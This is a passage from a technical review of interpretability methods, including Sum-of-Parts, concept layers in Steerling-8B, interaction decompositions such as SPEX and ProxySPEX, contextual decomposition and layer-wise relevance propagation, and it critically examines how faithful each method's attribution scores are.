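Contributions can also belong to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) argues that groups are necessary because contributions from single features cannot match a function with interactions. The paper measures the mismatch with two errors, each an absolute difference summed over all subsets S of the features. *Insertion error* compares the output for S with the sum of the contributions whose features are all in S. *Deletion error* compares the drop in output when S is removed with the sum of the contributions that use any feature in S.

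Their lower bounds concern two functions of on/off features: a product of d features, for deletion, and a sum of two overlapping products, for insertion. The theorems are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Under them, any feasible solution to a certain linear program gives a lower bound, but one such solution gives a bound of zero. The informative bounds come from solving the program for 2 to 20 features. You and colleagues fit exponential curves to these results but only conjecture that the growth is exponential.

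For the product, a short calculation proves the growth. The features are interchangeable and the total error is convex in the scores, so some list of equal scores is best. When d is even, a score of 2/d each minimises the total, which is then

C(d, d/2) − 1.

That is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty. But the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

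The bounds in You et al. limit how well one fixed list of additive scores can predict the effects of removing features. The paper concludes from them that networks with one contribution per feature cannot model even simple polynomials, but this does not follow, because a self-attributing network can change its contributions with the input, as the solution with 2·z1, 4·z1·z2 and 6·z1·z2·z3 does. Even a GAM that always returned 0 would be wrong about the product on only one of the 2^d inputs. The bounds therefore do not explain why self-attributing networks have been less accurate.

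More usefully, m groups are enough to bring both errors to zero for a polynomial with m terms. In the running example, the groups are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, and their contributions are the interaction coefficients 2, 4 and 6. Removing feature 2 removes the last two groups, and the output falls by 10, the sum of their contributions.

The Sum-of-Parts network works differently. An attention module selects up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing model, which training leaves unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. A second module then gives the groups weights, many of them zero, and the output is

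f(x) = Σ cᵢ · h(x on group i, 0 elsewhere).

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the group predictions. If the existing model were the running example and each group had at most two features, the output could never exceed 6. The theorem's groups can reach a total of 12 because they contribute interaction coefficients rather than whole predictions. The weights also depend on the entire input, so removing one group does more than subtract its term.

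You and colleagues tested the method on photographs, simulated maps of matter in the universe and questions about texts. They compared it with other self-attributing models and with attribution methods turned into predictors that keep only the highest-scoring fifth of the features.

| Model | Photographs (error) | Matter maps (squared error) | Text questions (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, whole input | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
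| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| Top fifth by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| FRESH (selects one group) | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the interpretable models, though it tied with one other on text. Its error on photographs was almost three times that of the unconstrained model. Some of its lead over SHAP may come from using more of the image, since 20 groups together can cover far more than a fifth of it. With two groups instead of five, its error rose by six percentage points, which would remove the lead.

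All the self-attributing models also got a perfect score on *fidelity*, which checks whether the contributions sum to the prediction, but they would get that score whatever the contributions were. A better test checked whether the class could be predicted from the shapes of the groups alone. If it could, the module that selects groups could be making the decision, and the group predictions would explain little. A classifier that received only the group outlines from Sum-of-Parts guessed the class correctly 0.1% of the time, no better than chance. With outlines from one of the converted attribution methods, accuracy reached 13.4%.

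### A language model trained to be explained

The company Guide Labs applied this approach to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for faithful scores:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict how an intervention, such as removing a word, will change the output. The gap between the predicted and the actual change must stay within a stated tolerance.
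- **Validity.** The intervention leads to states that the model met in training.

The second condition addresses the problem of inputs unlike the training data. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in text in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the words or word pieces. Inputs with masked words therefore resemble its training data, so the mask token is a natural baseline.

The scores for input words come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from the mask to the word but not on the blends of the two in between, although Madsen and colleagues write that it was trained on the whole path. They define a word's effect as the change in output when the mask replaces it, but Integrated Gradients can give a different number, as it does for every feature of the running example. None of the four interpretability measures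 they track compares word scores with the effects of masking.

The stronger guarantee concerns *concepts*, which are topics or styles with a written description. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

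The unknown concepts are directions that the model learns without labels. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next token is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Removing one concept at this layer while holding everything else fixed changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution.

The three parts again sum exactly to h whatever the concepts are, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. Training has to make the split meaningful. One loss trains the model to detect the labelled concepts, another trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between them. Training also randomly drops the residual so that the model cannot rely on it.

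Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual, then calculate the share that comes from concepts. This share was 85% after the main training run, 88% after a second stage and 89% after instruction tuning. It includes the unknown concepts, which have no description, and it ignores cancellation between positive and negative contributions. If the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown ones −9 and the residual 1, the share is 95%, although the residual supplies half of the net score of 2.

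In steering experiments, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the model's earlier layers and asked another language model whether the concept appeared in the text. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of validity, since the model had not seen such additions in training. After they trained the model with these additions, the average concept score rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The exact formula at the last layer did not predict the failure because it does not cover changes made earlier in the network.

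How much interpretability reduces capability is hard to isolate, because the models being compared also differ in training data and design. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction tuning, the gap was wider, with Steerling-8B at 33.6% and the three strongest models at 51.7% to 55.4%.

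In a cleaner comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Adding the layer changed the exponent that describes how fast the loss falls as computing power grows, from −0.060 to −0.070 for one type and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the other. The gap therefore changes with scale, in favour of the interpretable models, although Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset. That trend may not continue, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and so held them back the most. They also tried removing the residual, which would have sent every prediction entirely through concepts, but kept it because removing it reduced capability too much.

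## Breaking the model's function into interactions

Every score for a single feature depends on a rule for dividing joint effects. An analyst can avoid choosing a rule by reporting the joint effects themselves. In the running example, three interaction coefficients (2 for {1}, 4 for {1, 2} and 6 for {1, 2, 3}) are enough to reproduce the output on every mask. The three Shapley values don't determine the function, because the additive model 6·z1 + 4·z2 + 2·z3 has the same Shapley values but gives different outputs on six of the eight masks.

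Grouping conflicts disappear as well. If features 2 and 3 merge into one unit, feature 1 keeps its coefficient of 2, and the coefficient for feature 1 together with the unit is 4 + 6 = 10. In general, each coefficient of the merged game is the sum of the original coefficients whose features fall into exactly those units. The sums always agree because the method doesn't divide interactions among features. The drawback is length, since a model with ten features can have 1,023 coefficients.

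### Averaging over data instead of using a baseline

Statisticians have long used a similar decomposition called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which also splits a function into a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair and so on. It averages over data, whereas the coefficients a(T) use a single baseline. The constant is the average output. A feature's effect is the average output given its value, minus the constant. A pair's effect is the average output given both values, minus the constant and the two single effects.

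Suppose each feature in the example is on in half the data, independently of the others. The constant is then 2.75. For the full input, the single effects are 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75, the effects of the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are 1.75, 0.75 and 0.75, and the three-way effect is 0.75. These eight numbers add up to 12, but there were only three before. There are more now because the term 6·z1·z2·z3 contributes to all of them. The numbers would also change if the features were on more or less often.

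In return, the effects of independent features are uncorrelated, so each accounts for its own share of the output's variance. Here the single effects account for 70%, the pairs for 26% and the three-way effect for 4%. These shares explain the earlier R² values of 0.70 for the Banzhaf fit and 0.96 for Faith-Banzhaf.

### AND and OR interactions

A coefficient a(T) describes an AND effect, which occurs only when every member of T is present. AND effects are a clumsy way to describe redundancy. If any one of ten words is enough to make a review negative, and further ones add nothing, the decomposition needs all 1,023 coefficients, with alternating signs, to describe what a single OR effect could.

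Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, therefore split the output into two parts, one for each kind of effect:

v_and(L) = ½·v(L) + γ(L) and v_or(L) = ½·v(L) − γ(L).

Here γ(L) is a free number, one for each of the 2ⁿ masks. The effects are

I_and(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v_and(L)

I_or(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v_or(N without L),

with both sums over all L ⊆ T. The OR formula is the AND formula with "present" and "absent" swapped and the sign reversed. To fix γ, they minimise the sum of |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)| over all T, which favours explanations with few non-zero effects.

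The *matching theorem* says that for every S,

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ I_and(T) + Σ I_or(T),

where the first sum covers the non-empty subsets of S and the second covers every T that shares at least one feature with S.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five on/off features. The function adds the ANDs of {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} to the OR of {4, 5}. Those four effects describe it exactly, but so do six AND effects, because "4 or 5" equals z4 + z5 − z4·z5. The loss is lower for the first description, which has a total strength of 4 instead of 6. Different descriptions can also have the same loss, as in the earlier example of z1 + z2.

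### What the matching theorem proves

With AND effects alone, there are 2ⁿ outputs and 2ⁿ coefficients (counting the baseline output), so exactly one set of coefficients fits. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses this uniqueness in its proofs. The fit, like the reconstructions by Zheng and colleagues, would be just as exact for a table of random numbers. With OR effects added, a model with ten features has 2,046 effects to match 1,023 outputs (excluding the baseline), and the match is exact for every choice of γ.

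An exact match is therefore no evidence about the network, and Chen and colleagues accept that it does not guarantee faithfulness. The evidence has to come from three other findings: a few interactions are enough, a second extraction yields the same ones, and they also appear in other models.

#### Few interactions

There is good evidence that a small share of interactions can account for most of a model's output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of the input with minimal error. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues typically find 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, which is 2% to 7% of the 2,046 possible for the ten words they analyse. Zhou, Tang and colleagues found that 80% to 85% of interactions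 were negligible in the Go network KataGo.

The Go result is weaker than it looks. The 2,046 interaction effects only have to match 1,023 outputs, so minimising the loss can always make at least half of the effects exactly zero, even for random outputs. And 15% to 20% of 2,046 is still roughly 300 to 400 interactions for ten stones.

A theorem also predicts sparsity, under three conditions that Lou and colleagues summarise:

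- Interactions above some size have no effect.
- The average output rises as more features become present.
- With few features present, the average output is not too small compared with its value when more are present. The permitted drop follows a power law.

The first condition assumes much of the conclusion. It also looks doubtful for KataGo, where Zhou, Tang and colleagues found that most of the strong interactions involved many stones. They attribute this to the training games, which nearly always have similar numbers of black and white stones. Removing stones at random produces boards with unequal numbers, on which the network's score is biased. Some of the strong interactions may therefore reflect this bias more than what the network learned about Go.

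#### The same interactions twice

Chen and colleagues extracted interactions twice from the same BERT model and the same film-review sentences, changing only the starting values of γ. Of the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run, only 21% were the same.

They attribute this to local minima with similar losses. But each effect is a linear function of γ plus a constant, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. Either the optimisation stopped too early, in which case a better optimiser would help, or many different lists are equally sparse. In the second case, the data give no reason to choose one list over another, so calling any one of them the model's "inference patterns" goes too far.

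Noise is a second source of instability. An AND coefficient for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of typical size σ, the coefficient's error is about 32σ. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) warns that small noise can greatly change interactions among many features. The usual remedy is to learn a small correction to each output along with γ. This makes the list of interactions more stable, but the effects then match the real outputs only approximately, because they are fitted exactly to the corrected ones.

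#### The same interactions in other models

Chen and colleagues themselves respond by looking for interactions that several networks share, reasoning that these are less likely to be quirks of one network. This is a sensible way to test whether an interaction reflects the task, but a poor test of faithfulness to one model, because a model's quirks are part of what it does and someone debugging it may care about them most.

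Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open language models on the same prompts. They call an interaction shared if both models have it with the same sign, and measure

κ = |shared total| / (|shared total| + |non-shared total|).

Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, κ ranged from 61% to 77%. The paper describes this as more than two thirds, but 61% is below that. Shared interactions tended to involve fewer words and have stronger effects.

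By number, though, most interactions were not shared, with 2 to 22 shared and 58 to 78 not shared. κ is high partly because non-shared effects cancel out. For example, non-shared effects of +10 and −9 sum to 1, so if the shared effects total 2, κ is 67%, even though the non-shared effects are far stronger. Lou and colleagues treat such cancelling effects as noise, but they can also be real evidence that other evidence outweighs, as with the heart-attack neuron. They also learn the effects by following Chen and colleagues, whose method favours shared interactions. If that preference enters the extraction, some of the agreement comes from the method.

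### Reaching long inputs

Extracting the interactions among n features exactly takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, or about a thousand for ten features and a million for twenty. This is why Lou and colleagues pick ten words per prompt and Zhou, Tang and colleagues pick ten stones, keeping everything else fixed. Their results describe how those ten features interact against that background, and leave out interactions with any other word or stone.

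If only K interactions matter, a program can in principle find them without trying every mask. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a method for AND coefficients whose cost grows as n·K·log n. Kang and colleagues, some of whom developed that method, report that it fails in practice because AND coefficients amplify noise. Their later method, SPEX, uses Fourier coefficients instead:

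F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S), summed over all S.

The output on a mask S is then the sum of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · F(T) over all T. The sum adds F(T) if an even number of T's features are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. In the running example, the Fourier coefficients are the eight ANOVA numbers above, apart from signs. Each coefficient averages all the outputs, so independent errors shrink instead of growing.

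SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

1. **Run the model on a block of masks.** SPEX draws b random on/off patterns and uses all 2^b combinations of them. A feature is on in a combination if an odd number of the chosen patterns include it.
2. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** A Fourier transform of these outputs gives 2^b totals, each the sum of many F(T). If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large one.
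3. **Identify the set T.** SPEX repeats the block with a fixed set of features flipped in every mask. A bin's total changes sign if T has an odd number of members in the flipped set. Each repetition therefore yields one yes-or-no fact about T. An error-correcting code from digital communications determines which features to flip, so that the program can work out T even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the facts.
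4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX removes each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another one alone in its bin.

With three blocks, b = 8 and a code that can correct five errors, the method needs 31,488 masks for inputs of 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. For an input of just 100 features, a list of all sets of up to five features would have 79 million entries. The members of T also count towards the five errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger interactions. The method makes little sense for inputs of up to 14 features, because its nominal budget exceeds the number of masks that exist and an exact calculation would take less computation.

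### Fewer model runs

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model, so ProxySPEX uses about a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the outputs. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. At each split, it averages the coefficients of the two branches and assigns half their difference to the same sets with the splitting feature added. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full fit.

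ProxySPEX relies on interactions among many features being accompanied by interactions among subsets of those features, because trees add one feature at a time. To check this, its developers, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, took the feature sets with the strongest Fourier coefficients and removed one feature from each. On average, over 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the strongest. They conclude that interactions in language models are often hierarchical.

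This result supports using trees, but it isn't evidence that the model builds large interactions out of smaller ones. A single AND effect of three features, with no smaller interactions, would pass the test perfectly because it has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset. Trees did poorly in a simulation where the output depended on whether certain sets of five features had an odd or even number present, but this kind of rule is rare in language.

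In tests with a limited number of masks, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fit of single-feature scores. The same tests showed how much data SPEX needs. With 8·n·log₂ n masks, features chosen by SPEX changed the output more than those chosen by lasso on only one of four datasets. (The main text and appendix name different Llama models for the two question-answering datasets, so it is unclear which model those results describe.)

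One experiment tested ProxySPEX on parts of a network, so its evidence does not depend on predicting masked text. The features were the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention heads let each word draw on others. ProxySPEX measured the model's accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random sets of heads switched off, then chose which heads to keep. On new questions, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those lasso chose or with the best of 5,000 random choices.

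ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, is a 2026 successor that estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores. It fits trees in the same way but corrects for their mistakes by using linearity:

score of v = score of the trees + score of (v − the trees).

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second from the masks it already has. This correction adds noise, so the paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Over 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. Most of these errors are distances from the exact interaction scores, not errors in predicting the model's outputs. The paper did test predictions on CLIP, which matches images to text, and ProxySHAP again did better. The correction made it about ten times slower there without improving the result.

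### What the extra terms buy

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with other methods on three kinds of text. DistilBERT, a small model, classified film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered DROP questions, which require steps such as counting or adding facts from a passage, and HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For the questions, v measures how probable the model's original answer remains after masking. The features are words, except in HotpotQA, where they are sentences. The table gives the average R² on random masks, with Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order Kang and colleagues could compute.

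| Text | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 209 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | – | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |
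| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | – | – | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 | 73 |

SHAP's negative values mean that its scores predicted worse than a constant would. This is partly because SHAP forces the fit to be exact when all features are present and when none are. LIME and the Banzhaf value represent additive scores more fairly.

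Adding interactions raises R² by 0.2 to 0.3 on short and medium-length texts. The gain is smaller on long texts, at 0.12 for the longest reviews and 0.04 for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. Faith-Banzhaf does about as well as SPEX wherever it is available, so the improvement comes from including interactions and not from the way SPEX finds them. SPEX's search does make explanations shorter. A third-order Faith-Banzhaf explanation of a 31-word text has 4,991 scores, while SPEX needed about 200 terms for texts of that size.

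On long reviews, SPEX uses fewer terms than there are words, but the terms are harder to read than scores for individual words. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX finds the double negative. A reader can understand that pair at once, but Kang and colleagues concede that going through a list of 80 terms by hand is slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX are a flat list, so it is unclear whether its interactions match how people think.

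Fourier terms also describe odd and even numbers of features, while most readers will want to know which words work together. The conversion to AND coefficients is

a(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ F(R), summed over all R that contain T,

and the factor in front magnifies whatever the fit has left out. Dropping the three-way Fourier term from the running example costs only 4% of the variance, but it turns the AND coefficients into the earlier Faith-Banzhaf scores, in which feature 2 has −1.5 instead of 0. A high R² therefore supports the predictions as a whole without showing that each listed interaction is real.

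A reader can check an interaction by masking. For a pair of words, this takes four model runs: with both words, with each one alone and with neither, leaving the rest of the text in place. Kang and colleagues made a simpler check on a variant of the trolley problem where the trolley heads away from the people on the track. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in an irrelevant final sentence about not having stretched, and deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is a small counterexample to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, which criticises SPEX for not producing hypotheses that anyone could act on. But most of the evidence against the sentence was in the single-word terms, which are half the Banzhaf values with the sign reversed, so additive scores could have led to the same deletion.

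## Following contributions through the network's layers

Masking methods such as SPEX need only a network's outputs, but they need them for thousands of masked inputs. Other decomposition methods use one unmasked input and the activations the network computes for it. They split each activation into parts belonging to different features, as DeepLIFT and CAFE do, and follow the parts from layer to layer. Some carry the parts forward from the input, while others start with the output and divide it backward through the layers.

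Contributions are easy to follow through linear steps. If an activation is the sum of β, which comes from one phrase, and γ, which comes from everything else, a layer with weights W turns it into Wβ + Wγ. Other steps need a rule for dividing the result between the two parts. A bias term belongs to neither part, and a product of two activations contains cross terms. ReLU(β + γ) usually differs from ReLU(β) + ReLU(γ), and normalisation divides every activation by a number that depends on all of them. Any rule can keep the total exact by giving one part whatever the other does not get.

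### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and multiply their stored values by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much they keep. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every state into β, the contributions of the phrase alone, and γ, the contributions that involve any other word. When two split activations are multiplied, the method assigns only the β·β term to the phrase.

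Suppose a network computes the running example with explicit products. The method then assigns 2 to feature 1, 0 to each of features 2 and 3, and 6 to the group {1, 2}. These scores equal v(S), the output with only the group present, and the method finds them without masking. In each case the group's part and the rest sum to 12. But the three single-feature scores sum to 2, so the method is exact for every group without being additive across groups.

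Gates also apply nonlinear functions to sums, and these functions need their own rule. Murdoch and colleagues average each part's effect with and without the other part present, as RevealCancel does for positive and negative inputs.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other networks, including image classifiers. Their first version, built on the earlier rules, did poorly on deep image networks. They then changed the ReLU rule to

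β′ = ReLU(β) and γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β),

where β′ and γ′ are the two parts after the ReLU, and divided each bias in proportion to the absolute sizes of Wβ and Wγ.

The two rules disagree about the heart-attack neuron, ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2), for a patient with both symptoms.

| Part followed | Averaging rule (part, rest) | Later ReLU rule (part, rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.9, −0.9 |
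| Worse with breathing | −0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0 |
| Both symptoms | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Every entry sums to the neuron's output of 0. But under the later rule, the breathing symptom has no effect when scored as the chosen part, and the two separate scores sum to 0.9 although the pair scores 0. The averaging rule's scores add up here only because the neuron has two inputs. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) with every feature at 1, the rule gives scores of 1, 1 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5 instead of the neuron's output of 1.

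Under the averaging rule, the part meant to describe a phrase alone also depends on the words around it. Chest pain gets 0.45 next to the breathing symptom and 0.9 without it. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) warns that changing only the other words can shift the phrase's part in an LSTM. The later ReLU rule avoids this at the ReLU itself, but splitting the biases by size makes the phrase's part depend on the surrounding words again.

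A later version, in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), makes the choice of rule explicit by turning the list of interactions that count towards the phrase into a setting. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) extends the approach to a network that combines an LSTM with an attention layer.

Singh and colleagues also use the scores to find groups of features. Their procedure, agglomerative contextual decomposition, scores every feature, keeps those close to the highest score, and tries adding each neighbouring word or image patch. It ranks the enlarged groups by how much each addition changes the score, then repeats. In their illustration, "very good" gets a strongly positive score and "not very good" a negative one, a reversal that separate scores for the three words could not show.

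The tests of these methods measure usefulness more than faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores from an LSTM with the coefficients of a simple logistic regression on film reviews. The correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods, including one that removes each word in turn. On Yelp reviews, contextual decomposition reached 0.52, and the others ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. But an LSTM is worth using because it does something a logistic regression doesn't, so matching the regression's coefficients doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the LSTM.

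Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks from explanations of their predictions. On photographs, students beat chance only with the hierarchical method, though its lead over the others was not significant. A second test altered images of digits to fool the network and compared the order in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after. The two orders correlated at 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when occlusion scores guided the grouping. Singh and colleagues count this stability as a strength, but the alterations were designed to change the network's prediction, so an explanation that barely changes may have missed why the prediction changed.

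### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, work backward. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares again until it reaches the input. The *conservation rule* requires the relevance in every layer to sum to the output. If neuron k has relevance R(k), a common choice gives its input i

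R(k) · a(i)·w(i,k) / Σ a(h)·w(h,k), summed over all inputs h,

where a is an activation and w a weight. In practice, a small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone does not determine the scores. For example, the linear model 3·x1 − x2 outputs 2 when both features are 1. The formula above gives scores of 3 and −1. Splitting the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives 1.5 and 0.5, which also sum to 2, but x2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy.

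Relevance usually passes through a ReLU unchanged. The heart-attack neuron outputs 0, so it has no relevance to pass on and both symptoms get zero. On ReLU networks without biases, the common rule gives the gradient times the input, a reduction Sarpong and Commey list. On those networks, it therefore hides the same conflicts as Integrated Gradients and Rescale do with a baseline of zero.

### Attention weights and normalisation

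Transformers add steps that the original rule does not cover. In an attention layer, each word's new state is a weighted sum of "value" vectors from other words. The layer computes the weights by comparing two other sets of vectors, queries and keys, and applying a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer therefore multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input.

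*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced a version now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. All relevance goes to the values, so words receive none for their effect on the weights. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) instead give half the relevance to the weights and half to the values. They justify the equal split with the Shapley value of a product, using a baseline of zero. For the softmax they multiply the gradient by the input, which does not conserve relevance among the inputs because a softmax returns non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

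Both methods treat the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant. Doubling the layer's input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the layer's actual gradient times its input is close to zero, and using that gradient would assign nearly all the relevance to a bias term.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that both versions can be computed by changing which quantities are treated as constants, then multiplying the gradient by the input. This change does not affect any output. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which parts of the computation to treat as constant when assigning credit.

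Later work extends the rules. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers break conservation because they ignore the positional encoding, which represents each word's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations rather than layer types, so that new architectures do not each need their own set.

### Same outputs, different scores

With equal splitting, the scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies. If a network computes the term 6·z1·z2·z3 by multiplying z1 and z2 first, z3 gets half the relevance and z1 and z2 get a quarter each. The table applies this rule to three ways of computing the running example.

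| Computation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·z1 + 4·z1·z2 + 6·(z1·z2)·z3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2·z1 + 4·z1·z2 + 6·z1·(z2·z3) | 7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| z1·(2 + z2·(4 + 6·z3)) | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The first two rows are the Owen values for the groupings {1, 2}, {3} and {1}, {2, 3}. The order of multiplication has the same effect as a choice of groups, but a programmer chose the order for speed. In the last row, the constants 2 and 4 act as biases and absorb part of the relevance, so the feature scores sum to 10.

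*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two attention networks without a softmax. The networks shared all their weights and computed the same function of small digit images, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave both networks the same scores, as did leave-one-out (occlusion).

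Dependence on the implementation can still be useful when it reveals opposing pathways such as 5·z1 and −3·z1, as it does in CAFE, but users learn nothing comparable from the order of multiplication.

These methods are closer to the network's computation than masking is in two ways. They use the activations of the real input, so the network's odd reactions to gaps cannot distort them, and they also score the neurons in between. But the network computes only the totals, and the rule splits them into parts. For a patient with both symptoms, the heart-attack neuron returns 0, and the rule determines whether that 0 is split into 0.9 and −0.9 or into 0.45 and −0.45.

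### Hidden states as sums over words

Part of the decomposition is exact in a transformer because each layer adds its result to a running state. The final state is therefore the initial word vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. If the last normalisation is held constant, the score for a possible next word is a linear function of that state, so it splits into one contribution per block.

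ALTI-Logit (Ferrando et al., 2023) goes further and divides each attention block's contribution among the words it drew on. This again requires treating the attention weights and normalisation as constant. By a late layer, the state at one word's position also contains information from other words, so ALTI-Logit traces this mixing back through the layers. For each layer, it estimates a matrix of how much every position contributed to every other, then multiplies the matrices together.

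It does not divide the MLP blocks. As Arras and colleagues write the result,

score for the next word = Σ (contributions of input words) + Σ (contributions of MLP blocks),

leaving out biases. The sum is exact, but the words alone do not account for the output. A user who sees only the word scores cannot tell how much remains in the MLP blocks.

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on 29,000 sentences where a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They treated the verb's subject as the word that should have the highest attribution score and measured its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

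| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, constant attention | AttnLRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| GPT2-small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 |

The best method varies by model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. A network may also get the verb right by using some other word, and a faithful method would then score lower. Still, the results don't support using one rule for every transformer.

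### Tests against masking

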